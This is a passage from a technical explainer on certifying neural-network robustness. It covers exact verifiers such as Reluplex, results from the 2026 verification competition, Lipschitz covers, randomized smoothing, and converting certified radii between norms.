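- If x1 ≥ x2, then s = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 · x2, which is also at least 2 − 2r.

Every input in the square belongs to at least one of the two cases, so s is positive on the whole square for every r below 1, which recovers the full radius. The second case needs the formula 2 · x2, because separate intervals for the two ReLUs would still give only 2 − 4r.

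A program can also split the input region. For r = 0.9, cutting the square into ten vertical strips of width 0.18 is enough to prove the property with intervals alone. In a strip where x1 runs from a to a + 0.18, the first ReLU is at least a + 0.1 and the second is at most a + 0.08, so s is at least 0.02. The number of strips must exceed r/(1 − r), so r = 0.99 requires 100 strips, and the number grows without limit as r approaches 1. The ReLU split needs two cases for each of these radii.

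Anderson and colleagues' program searches a region for a counterexample, tries to prove the property if it finds none, and splits the region in two if the proof fails. To avoid splitting forever near a tie, it also accepts as counterexamples points that miss being one by less than a small tolerance. The program solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal, an earlier tool.

Each split on a ReLU can double the number of cases. *Reluplex* and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) both note that a naive program may have to examine all 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. However, only the ReLUs whose input changes sign within the region need a split, and good bounds can settle many cases before the program divides them further.

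### Exact solvers and the largest radius

An exact solver certifies robustness by searching for a counterexample, which is an input in the ball that satisfies all the network's equations and gets a different label. If no such input exists, the label is constant in the ball.

Once every ReLU is fixed to one case, all the conditions are linear equations and inequalities. In the second case above, a counterexample would have to satisfy 2 · x2 ≤ 0 and x2 ≥ 1 − r, which contradict each other for every r below 1. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, finds a solution or a contradiction in finitely many steps, even with thousands of variables.

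*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) extends the simplex method to ReLUs. It gives each ReLU an input variable and an output variable, and at first doesn't require the output to equal the ReLU of the input. If the linear conditions contradict each other, no counterexample exists and the property is proved. Otherwise, the program repairs one ReLU at a time, though each repair may break another condition. When repairs aren't enough, it splits the problem in two, one for each case of a ReLU. The program could handle networks an order of magnitude larger than earlier methods, including aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each.

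A method like this is complete, because with enough time and memory it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Brau and colleagues point out that a complete verifier can also find a radius by bisection. At (1, 1), the point (1, −0.6) has label B, so the ℓ∞ radius is between 0 and 1.6. Each check at the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it:

| Radius checked | Result | Remaining interval |
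|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | proof | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| 1.2 | counterexample | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1.0 | counterexample, such as (1, 0) | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| 0.9 | proof | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| 0.95 | proof | 0.95 to 1.0 |

The lower end of the search interval is always a certified radius. Starting from an interval of length 1, ten checks locate the robustness radius to within 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image. With interval bounds instead of a complete verifier, the certified radius would stay below 0.5, because every check at 0.5 or above would return "unknown".

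In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured radii this way for 12 widely studied MNIST networks. They checked several radii at once and stopped any check that another result had made unnecessary. On 11 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are fairly small and a few are much larger. Radii on training and test images didn't differ significantly. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to give dependable distributions. When a check runs out of time, the interval around the true radius stays wide.

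Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a verification method that is fast on every network. Such a method would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

A translation from logic shows where the difficulty comes from. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, and build a network that adds up these penalties:

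- For each variable x, the penalty x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between.
- For the clause "a or b or not c", the penalty ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, provided that all three inputs are 0 or 1. Other clauses have similar penalties.

The label is A if the total is positive and B if it is 0. The closed ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, …, 0.5) contains all inputs with values from 0 to 1. The label is A throughout this ball exactly when no choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A complete verifier therefore solves the logic problem by checking this one ball.

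The 2026 competition included 100 networks built by a related translation from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables each. Four tools settled all 100 correctly, although 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false values. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, about 94%, by proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

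Comparing the winner with SuperSimple shows how much case splitting adds, because SuperSimple uses linear bounds but never splits.

| Networks | Inputs | Problems | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 54 |
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 150 | 121 | 29 | 120 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 0 |
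| TinyImageNet image classifier | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 0 |

Bounds alone were almost enough on the malware networks, but splitting more than doubled the number of proofs on ACAS Xu. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, while the original runs had taken from seconds to days and some never finished. The zeros for the two image datasets are partly due to the designers having removed images that simple bounds could certify.

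The difficulty depends on more than a network's size. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, for perturbations that ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. It proved only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. Another set of networks, which classify traffic signs, has layers that round values to 1 or −1, a discontinuous step function. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of these networks, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

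These proofs are less certain than a checked mathematical proof. The competition's organisers accept a tool's answer that the property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was marked as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal for the competition.

Time limits can also make it impossible to say which of two networks is more robust. One competition entrant trained several networks to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each test image. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the results were:

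| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but if all the unsettled images were robust and correctly labelled, the wider network would be ahead, with 74.61% against 72.62%. A Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network and never times out, but when it fails to certify an image, the true radius is as uncertain as it is after a timeout.

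### Covering a region with finitely many cells

Checking finitely many samples can certify robustness if a Lipschitz bound covers the gaps between them. This method is older than those above and works well when the perturbation has only one parameter.

Suppose someone rotates an image by an angle θ between −30 and 30 degrees. Divide this range into 600 cells of 0.1 degree each, so that no angle is more than 0.05 degrees from the centre of its cell. Let m(θ) be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and suppose m changes by at most K per degree. If

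m(θ) > 0.05 · K

at the centre of every cell, then m is positive at every angle in the range. With K = 10, the network needs a margin above 0.5 in each of 600 runs. These runs prove a statement about infinitely many rotations.

K has to combine the network's Lipschitz constant with the rate at which the rotated image changes with the angle. The image must depend continuously on the angle. If the rotation program moves each pixel to the nearest grid position, pixel values jump as the angle changes and no K exists. Blending neighbouring pixels avoids the jumps.

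In the competition's related MetaRoom problems, a camera moves along one axis or turns around another. The designers recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel during a tiny movement and asked for a proof covering the resulting 5,376-dimensional box. The best tools found proofs for 93 of the 100 problems and counterexamples for 6. The box contains many images that no camera movement produces, so a counterexample may not be a view the camera could record.

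The turns in MetaRoom are as small as 0.00025 degrees in either direction. Covering the range from −30 to 30 degrees with cells of that size would take 120,000 proofs instead of 600 runs, though the number of cells grows only in proportion to the range.

Another set of problems attaches a classifier to a generative network that slants handwritten digits. The verifier checks a ball in the generator's input space, and six tools settled all 72 problems. These proofs cover the images that the generator can produce, which may differ from real slanted handwriting.

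Finite checks combined with Lipschitz continuity can also approximate the robustness radius. In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu (2020) computes upper and lower bounds that converge to it. For images, Wu describes the search as a game in which one player picks a feature, such as the region around a traffic sign, and the other picks the pixels to change within it.

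Covers fail when every pixel can change independently. Consider a 32 by 32 colour image in which each of the 3,072 values may change by up to 8 steps in either direction. That gives 17 levels for each value and

17³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁷⁸⁰

combinations. A coarser grid doesn't help much, since two cells per value already make about 10⁹²⁵ cells.

No arrangement of cells avoids exponential growth with the number of inputs. In d dimensions, a ball of radius w has (w/r)ᵈ times the volume of a ball of radius r, so covering it takes at least (w/r)ᵈ of the smaller balls. With the ℓ∞ constant of 4 from the product of layers, a grid of 10 by 10 cells certifies a radius of 0.9 for the two-input network at (1, 1). Ten cells per input would make 1,000 cells for three inputs and 10³⁰⁷² for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs.

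This growth limits methods that certify small cells one by one. Interval bounds and linear relaxations never list the cells, so the growth doesn't show that high-dimensional certificates are impossible. Nor does it show that networks with many inputs are less robust. A cube in 3,072 dimensions has 2³⁰⁷² corners, but the smallest value of a weighted sum over the cube is its value at the centre minus r times the sum of the absolute weights. Each input can take its worst value independently, so a single sum replaces the search through all the corners. This is how the tools could prove properties of VGG16 with 150,528 inputs.

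Exact methods can still take exponential time in the worst case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies how to decide whether a ReLU network's output is ever positive. For a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and a description of N bits, it gives algorithms that take about N^((ℓ − 1) · d) steps. This is polynomial in N when ℓ and d are fixed, but for images the exponent is in the thousands.

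## Adding random noise to make a classifier continuous

Exact verifiers need every weight of a network, and their running time can grow exponentially with its size. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by certifying a different classifier, which runs the original network on many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common label. The new classifier's robustness radii can be proved without knowing the original network's internals, so the method works for networks of any size and design.

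Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first such guarantee using inequalities from differential privacy, a theory about protecting individual records in a dataset. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

### From labels to probabilities

Let f be the label function of the original classifier, called the base classifier. The noise z is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which the designer chooses. For each class c, let

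p_c(x) = the probability that f(x + z) = c.

The smoothed classifier g gives x the class with the largest p_c(x), so these probabilities serve as its scores.

They are continuous even if f is continuous nowhere. Suppose f has one input. For x > 0, it gives label A to irrational numbers and B to rational ones, and for x ≤ 0 it does the reverse. Every interval contains both kinds of number, so no input has a positive robustness radius. But x + z is irrational with probability 1. The noisy input therefore gets label A with the same probability as x + z > 0, and

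p_A(x) = Φ(x/σ),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below a. Φ is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The smoothed classifier gives label A to every x > 0, with robustness radius x. Its label still jumps at 0, as the label of any classifier with two classes on a connected domain must do somewhere.

For a general f, think of the noise around x as a cloud, and of p_c(x) as the share of the cloud that lands on inputs with label c. If x moves to x + h, the cloud moves too, but for a short h the old and new clouds overlap almost completely. Both are equally dense on the flat surface halfway between x and x + h. The set of inputs whose share grows most is everything beyond this surface. Its share rises from Φ(−‖h‖/(2σ)) to Φ(‖h‖/(2σ)), where ‖h‖ is the ℓ2 norm. So for every class of every base classifier,

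|p_c(x + h) − p_c(x)| ≤ 2Φ(‖h‖/(2σ)) − 1.

The right-hand side is a modulus of continuity. It gives the defender in the ε–δ game a winning answer for every ε below 1:

δ = 2σ · Φ⁻¹((1 + ε)/2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number a for which Φ(a) = p. For ε = 0.04, δ is about 0.1σ. The same δ works at every input, so the class probabilities are uniformly continuous, and nobody has to know anything about the network to compute it.

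### Deriving the radius

This modulus has a slope of at most about 0.4/σ, so that value is a Lipschitz constant for each class probability. Dividing the margin by twice this constant certifies a radius of at most about 1.25σ, because two probabilities differ by at most 1. A larger radius is possible because a probability close to 1 can fall only slowly at first. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) use this in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* by applying Φ⁻¹ to the probabilities. They prove that Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) has the Lipschitz constant 1/σ in the ℓ2 norm.

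This short proof uses an argument by Cohen and colleagues. Suppose the base classifier gives label A to a share pA of the noisy inputs around x. When x moves to x + h, this share falls most if the inputs without label A are those where the noise density grows by the largest factor. This factor depends only on how far an input lies from x in the direction of h, and it increases with that distance. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to h, with label A on the near side and another label beyond it.

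For the near side to hold the share pA, this boundary has to lie at distance σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) from x. The move brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by ‖h‖, which leaves A with the share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖h‖/σ). Every other base classifier leaves A with at least as much, so

Φ⁻¹(p_A(x + h)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) − ‖h‖/σ.

The same holds for any class, and exchanging x and x + h gives the bound in the other direction.

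Now let pA be the probability of the most likely class at x and pB that of the runner-up. A perturbation h lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most ‖h‖/σ, and raises Φ⁻¹ of any other class's probability by at most as much. Class A stays ahead while 2‖h‖/σ is less than the gap between Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB). The certified radius is therefore

> r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula becomes r = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and pA = 0.99 gives 1.16.

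Cohen and colleagues also prove that pA and pB alone can't guarantee a radius larger than r. For any perturbation h longer than r, some base classifier with a flat boundary has the same probabilities at x but a different smoothed label at x + h. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing doesn't change its labels, and r is the exact distance from x to the boundary.

In the two-input network, where the inputs with label A form a wedge, the base classifier labels a noisy copy of (1, 1) as A with probability 0.976 when σ = 0.5. The certified radius at (1, 1) is 0.99, slightly below the base classifier's robustness radius of 1. Smoothing changes the label near the corner of the wedge. The base classifier labels (0, 0.1) as A, but only 44% of the noisy copies of this point fall inside the wedge, so the smoothed classifier labels it as B.

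### What the samples guarantee

For a neural network, nobody can compute pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label, A, as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get label A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
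4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The last step uses the two-class formula, which is valid for more classes because pB is at most 1 − pA. The resulting certificate has a new quantifier at the front:

> With probability at least 1 − α over the sampled noise, if the program returns a label A and a radius r, then g(x + h) = A for every h with ‖h‖ < r.

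The probability is over the random draw of noise samples, so a certificate from a successful draw holds for every h in the ball, including the one an attacker would pick. An unlucky draw can give a radius that is too large. With α = 0.001, the expected number of such errors among 10,000 test images is at most 10. The bound also assumes that the noise is independent of the input, so an attacker must not be able to predict it.

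The certificate applies only to g, so f may still have adversarial examples inside the ball. For the |x| network, where only the input 0 has label B, g gives label A everywhere, so every radius is valid for g, but 0 is still an adversarial example for f. Tests with random noise are good evidence about g, because the votes on noisy copies define g, but they are not good evidence about f.

The number of samples limits the certified radius. If all n samples get label A, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), because any smaller pA would produce this result with probability below α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. No classifier can get a larger certified radius from that many samples, even one that always returns A and is therefore robust at every radius.

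| Samples, all with label A | Certified radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples with a unanimous vote, and 5σ takes about 24 million. When the vote is less unanimous, sampling error reduces the radius only slightly. If 99,000 of 100,000 samples get label A, the lower bound on pA is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ if pA were known to be 0.99.

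Hu and colleagues, whose LipNeXt networks are certified without randomness, argue that even an error rate below 0.1% rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that reducing it takes significantly more samples. The increase is modest, however. When all samples agree, the radius depends only on σ and ln(1/α)/n, so lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius. If the number of samples stays at 100,000, the stricter α lowers the maximum radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The risk never reaches zero, though, and smoothing still needs thousands of network runs per image, which is their other objection.

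In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Predicting a label without a radius needs far fewer samples and took 0.15 seconds with 100. Their prediction program abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this, as with GloRo networks. Just inside the certified radius, pA may be barely above 1/2, so the program often abstains even though the label of g hasn't changed.

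### Does high dimension defeat smoothing?

Gaussian noise in d dimensions has an ℓ2 norm of about σ√d. With σ = 0.25, that is about 14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 97 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. The radius certified with 100,000 samples is much smaller, at most 0.95. Whether smoothing suffers from a "curse of dimensionality", as several papers conclude, depends on the norm.

For ℓp norms with p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks as the input dimension d grows. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that this limit shrinks like d^(1/p − 1/2) for a large class of noise distributions in which each coordinate's noise is drawn independently from the same distribution. For the ℓ∞ norm, the limit shrinks like 1/√d. ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images,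 so their ℓ∞ limit is 7 times smaller. For p = 2 the exponent is 0, so this result gives no dependence on dimension.

Changing the noise distribution doesn't remove the ℓ∞ limit. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that certifies an ℓ∞ radius r for all base classifiers must have variance at least on the order of d · r² in 99% of the pixels. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the noise drowns out the image when d is large enough.

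Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, extend the negative results to the ℓ2 norm, for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin. Apart from a correction of less than one part in a million, their bound is

r < (5/√d) · Ψ⁻¹(pA),

where Ψ⁻¹(pA) is the length that the noise stays below with probability pA. The factor 5/√d suggests that the radius must shrink as d grows. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, read it that way and write that the limit diminishes at a rate of 1/√d.

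For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, it doesn't. The length Ψ⁻¹(pA) is itself about σ√d, which cancels the √d in the denominator and leaves a limit of about 5σ. At pA = 0.999, the figures are:

| Dataset | d | Ψ⁻¹(0.999) | Limit from the bound | Radius σ · Φ⁻¹(0.999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 57.6σ | 5.20σ | 3.09σ |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 390.2σ | 5.03σ | 3.09σ |

The radius formula doesn't contain d, and the bound stays well above the radius in both cases. Xia and colleagues plot the bound with σ = 1/√d, as Wu and colleagues do on a poster about their result, so the decline in these plots comes from the shrinking σ. This choice makes sense for a network that tolerates noise only up to a fixed total length, because σ must then fall as d rises. Training on noisy images can remove that restriction, and Wu and colleagues say that such training eases the limitations in practice.

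Cohen and colleagues argue that σ can grow with image resolution. If the same picture has 224 by 224 pixels instead of 56 by 56, averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels divides the standard deviation of the noise by 4. A network could therefore handle four times as much noise per pixel, and its ℓ2 radius would be four times as large. This works only if the additional pixels are largely redundant, as neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be.

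Their results also contradict the idea that certified ℓ2 robustness generally gets worse as input dimension grows. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 49% on ImageNet and 43% on CIFAR-10. At radius 1, it was 37% and 22%, respectively. ImageNet has far more input dimensions and 100 times as many classes, so if dimension had a strong effect, accuracy there should have been much lower.

### Ways around the limits

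The radius formula assumes the worst base classifier with the given vote shares. More information about the network can rule out this worst case. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a second set of samples with only short noise vectors. A classifier with a flat boundary, the worst case in the derivation above, mislabels inputs with short noise almost as often as inputs with long noise. A network that makes no errors on short noise can't be that classifier, so its certified radius is larger.

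Suppose the network classifies an input correctly whenever the added Gaussian noise is shorter than its median length. Li and colleagues prove that smoothing with noise whose length varies more than that of Gaussian noise then certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d, provided the input dimension d is sufficiently large. This bound is 7.8σ for ImageNet, if its dimension is large enough for the theorem, while the same expression gives 1.1σ for CIFAR-10. Because the bound grows like √d, the ℓ∞ radius it implies does not shrink as d increases.

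Sampling can prove only that a network rarely errs on short noise, not that it never does. For this weaker condition, Li and colleagues rely on numerical calculations and experiments instead of a theorem. With 100,000 samples, their radii were consistently larger than those of ordinary smoothing. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution* (2024) finds noise distributions that improve the constant in the √d result.

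A known Lipschitz constant for the base classifier also adds information, because it rules out the worst case, which has an abrupt jump. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a radius that uses this constant.

The dual smoothing method of Xia and colleagues divides an image into two smaller ones by taking alternate diagonals from each block of 2 by 2 pixels. It smooths a classifier on each half and adds up their class probabilities. Let pA and p′A be the probabilities of class A in the two halves, and h and h′ the parts of the perturbation that fall on them. A wins if its two probabilities still add up to more than 1, which the Lipschitz property of Φ⁻¹ guarantees as long as

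‖h‖ + ‖h′‖ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(pA) + Φ⁻¹(p′A)).

The sum on the left is at most √2 times the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation, so the certified radius is (σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) + Φ⁻¹(p′A)). If the two probabilities are equal, this is √2 times the ordinary radius. That factor doesn't grow with dimension, although Xia and colleagues describe the gain as a slower rate of decline. Each half contains less information than the whole picture, which can lower the probabilities.

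In the experiments, the gain outweighed this loss. On ImageNet, putting a denoiser in front of the classifier raised certified accuracy from 46.2% to 53.4% at radius 0.5 and from 0 to 24.4% at radius 2. Ordinary smoothing scored 0 at radius 2 because of the limit on samples. With 100,000 samples and a σ of at most 0.5, it could certify no radius above 1.91.

### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

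Much of the progress since 2019 has come from base classifiers that classify noisy inputs more accurately. Salman and colleagues trained the base classifier on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. Later researchers put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an existing classifier. The radius formula still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier.

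| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 43% | 22% | 49% | 19% |
| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 58% | 38% | 56% | 28% |
| Xia and colleagues, 2024 | 67.9% | 42.4% | 58.4% | 29.0% |

Each figure comes from the noise level and training method that did best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves every figure in its row. Xia and colleagues tested only every hundredth ImageNet image, about 500 in total, so differences of a percentage point or two on ImageNet mean little.

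Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace some of the remaining errors to the denoiser. It estimates the noise in one step and subtracts it, so the classifier receives the clean image plus any error in that estimate. Ordinary classifiers are not trained on such images. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that makes this error as harmful as possible and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report the highest ℓ2 certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

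Using a single σ for all inputs is another limitation, because low noise works better for small radii and high noise for large ones. Choosing σ separately for each image could invalidate the certificate, since an attacker's change to the image might also change σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the radius formula still holds within any ball on which σ is constant. Their first smoothed network selects σ and certifies a ball where it stays constant, and their second classifies the whole image with that σ, unlike the similarly named method that divides the image. The certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. Each network is allowed a failure probability of α/2, so the total is at most α.

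Sun and colleagues' method improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over earlier methods that adapt σ to the input, by 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75. These are relative gains, so a 20% gain would raise an accuracy of 40% to 48%. On ImageNet, the gain at radius 1 was 17.1%. The additional network increases the computation needed for predictions by about 60%.

Smoothing still compares well with networks that have a fixed Lipschitz constant at larger ℓ2 radii. On ImageNet at radius 1, LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy, about half of the 44.1% that Xia and colleagues reported for smoothing. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt reached 55.8% at radius 108/255 (about 0.42), while smoothing reached 67.9% at the larger radius of 0.5. However, LipNeXt's certificates take far less computation.

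Three papers from 2026 propose ways to reduce the computation that sampling requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a linear approximation of the network near each input and calculates the effect of the noise with formulas. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification that is nearly ten times as fast. A proof that the resulting certified radius also holds for the original smoothed network would have to bound the approximation error.

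*RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares, so a new image no longer needs thousands of runs. A single calibration on other examples turns the predictions into radii that are valid with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes certificates that need less computation, with "marginal guarantees", which hold on average over inputs. Sampling bounds the chance of error at α for each input separately, whereas an average guarantee allows certificates to fail far more often for some inputs than for others. The average guarantee also requires new inputs to resemble the calibration examples, and an attacker's inputs may not.

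## How norms and dimension change what a radius means

Smoothing and 1-Lipschitz networks usually certify ℓ2 radii, while verification tools mostly work with ℓ∞ balls. A function of finitely many numbers that is continuous in one norm is continuous in every other, but converting a certified radius to another norm can shrink it by a factor of hundreds.

### Converting a radius

For every perturbation h of d values,

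‖h‖∞ ≤ ‖h‖2 ≤ √d · ‖h‖∞.

The square of the ℓ2 norm is the sum of d squared changes. The largest of these is ‖h‖∞², so the sum lies between ‖h‖∞² and d‖h‖∞². Taking square roots gives ‖h‖∞ ≤ ‖h‖₂ ≤ √d ‖h‖∞. The first inequality is an equality if only one value changes, and the second is if all values change by the same magnitude.

Suppose a δ works for a given ε in the ℓ∞ norm. The same δ works in ℓ2, because every perturbation h with ℓ2 norm below δ also has ℓ∞ norm below δ. Conversely, if δ works in ℓ2, then δ/√d works in ℓ∞, where d is the input dimension. Continuity requires only that δ be positive, so a function that is continuous in one norm is continuous in the other. Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are related in this way, with some pair of constants.

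Zhou and colleagues note that this is no longer true in infinitely many dimensions. For example, for the function f(x) = ‖x‖2 at the point 0, the largest δ in the ℓ∞ norm that works for a given ε is ε/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. This is positive for every finite d but shrinks toward 0 as d grows, and in infinitely many dimensions no positive δ works.

The same inequalities convert certificates:

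> An ℓ∞ radius r is also a valid ℓ2 radius. An ℓ2 radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the general factor for converting an ℓp radius to an ℓq radius: d^(1/q − 1/p) if q is larger than p, and 1 otherwise. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) uses the factor 1/√d to obtain ℓ∞ radii from smoothing.

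How much a conversion loses depends on the boundary. In the two-input network, the robustness radius at (1, 1) is 1 in both norms, so dividing the ℓ2 radius by √2 gives too small a result. At (−1, 3) the radii are √2 and 1, and the conversion is exact. For a flat boundary in d dimensions, the ℓ2 radius exceeds the ℓ∞ radius by the factor

(sum of the absolute weights) / (ℓ2 norm of the weights).

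This factor is 1 if the score depends on a single value and √d if all weights have the same size. For independent Gaussian weights it is about 0.8 · √d, so for a flat boundary that depends on the whole image, the factor is usually a large fraction of its maximum, √d.

On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0090, or 2.3 of the 255 grey levels. On ImageNet, √d is about 388, and a radius of 1 guarantees only 0.66 grey levels. The same ℓ2 radii allow much larger changes if fewer values change. If k values all change by the same amount, that amount must stay below r/√k:

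| Values that change | Limit on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 0.5, in grey levels | Limit on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 1, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127.5 | 255 |
| 3 (one pixel) | 73.6 | 147.2 |
| 48 (a 4 by 4 patch) | 18.4 | 36.8 |
| 3,072 (a 32 by 32 patch) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 150,528 (an ImageNet image) | – | 0.66 |

The ImageNet radius therefore covers a change of one grey level in at most 43% of an image's values.

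An ℓ2 certificate on CIFAR-10 would need a radius of 1.74 to cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255, the size that most attacks on this dataset use. Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 can't be compared directly with certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, because neither ball contains the other.

### Volume

In an even number of dimensions d, an ℓ2 ball of radius r has the volume

π^(d/2) · r^d / (d/2)!

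An ℓ2 ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1). For d = 3,072 and r = 0.5, π^(d/2) is about 10^763.6, r^d is about 10^−924.8 and Γ(d/2 + 1) is about 10^4229.2, so the volume is about 10^−4390. The cube of all images with values from 0 to 1 has volume 1, so a certificate with radius 0.5 covers almost none of the possible images.

A ball of radius 0.5 is the largest that fits in the cube of possible images, so its tiny share of the cube's volume is not a strong objection to certificates. Centred on the mid-grey image, it touches all 6,144 faces. The largest ball fills 79% of a square but only 0.25% of a ten-dimensional cube, and the share keeps falling as the dimension grows because more of the volume lies toward the corners. In 3,072 dimensions, the corners are 27.7 from the centre.

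ℓ∞ balls have small volumes too. A radius of 0.495 around the mid-grey image lets every value move almost to black or white, yet this ball fills only about 4 · 10^−14 of the cube. Doubling a radius multiplies the volume by about 10^925, while an attacker only has to move the input twice as far.

A certificate is useful against changes of limited size, so it has to cover every direction around an input but doesn't need to cover a large share of all images. Certifying the whole input space in advance is impractical because a ball of radius 0.5 has so little volume that it would take more than 10^4390 of them.

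Volume is also a poor measure of how close the counterexamples are. Huang and colleagues' relaxed version of robustness allows counterexamples to fill a small fraction of the ball. Suppose a flat boundary lies a tenth of the ball's radius from its centre. In 3,072 dimensions, the region beyond the boundary contains about one part in 70 million of the ball's volume. The ball would pass a test that allows one part in a million, although its radius is ten times the robustness radius.

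### Random noise and the worst direction

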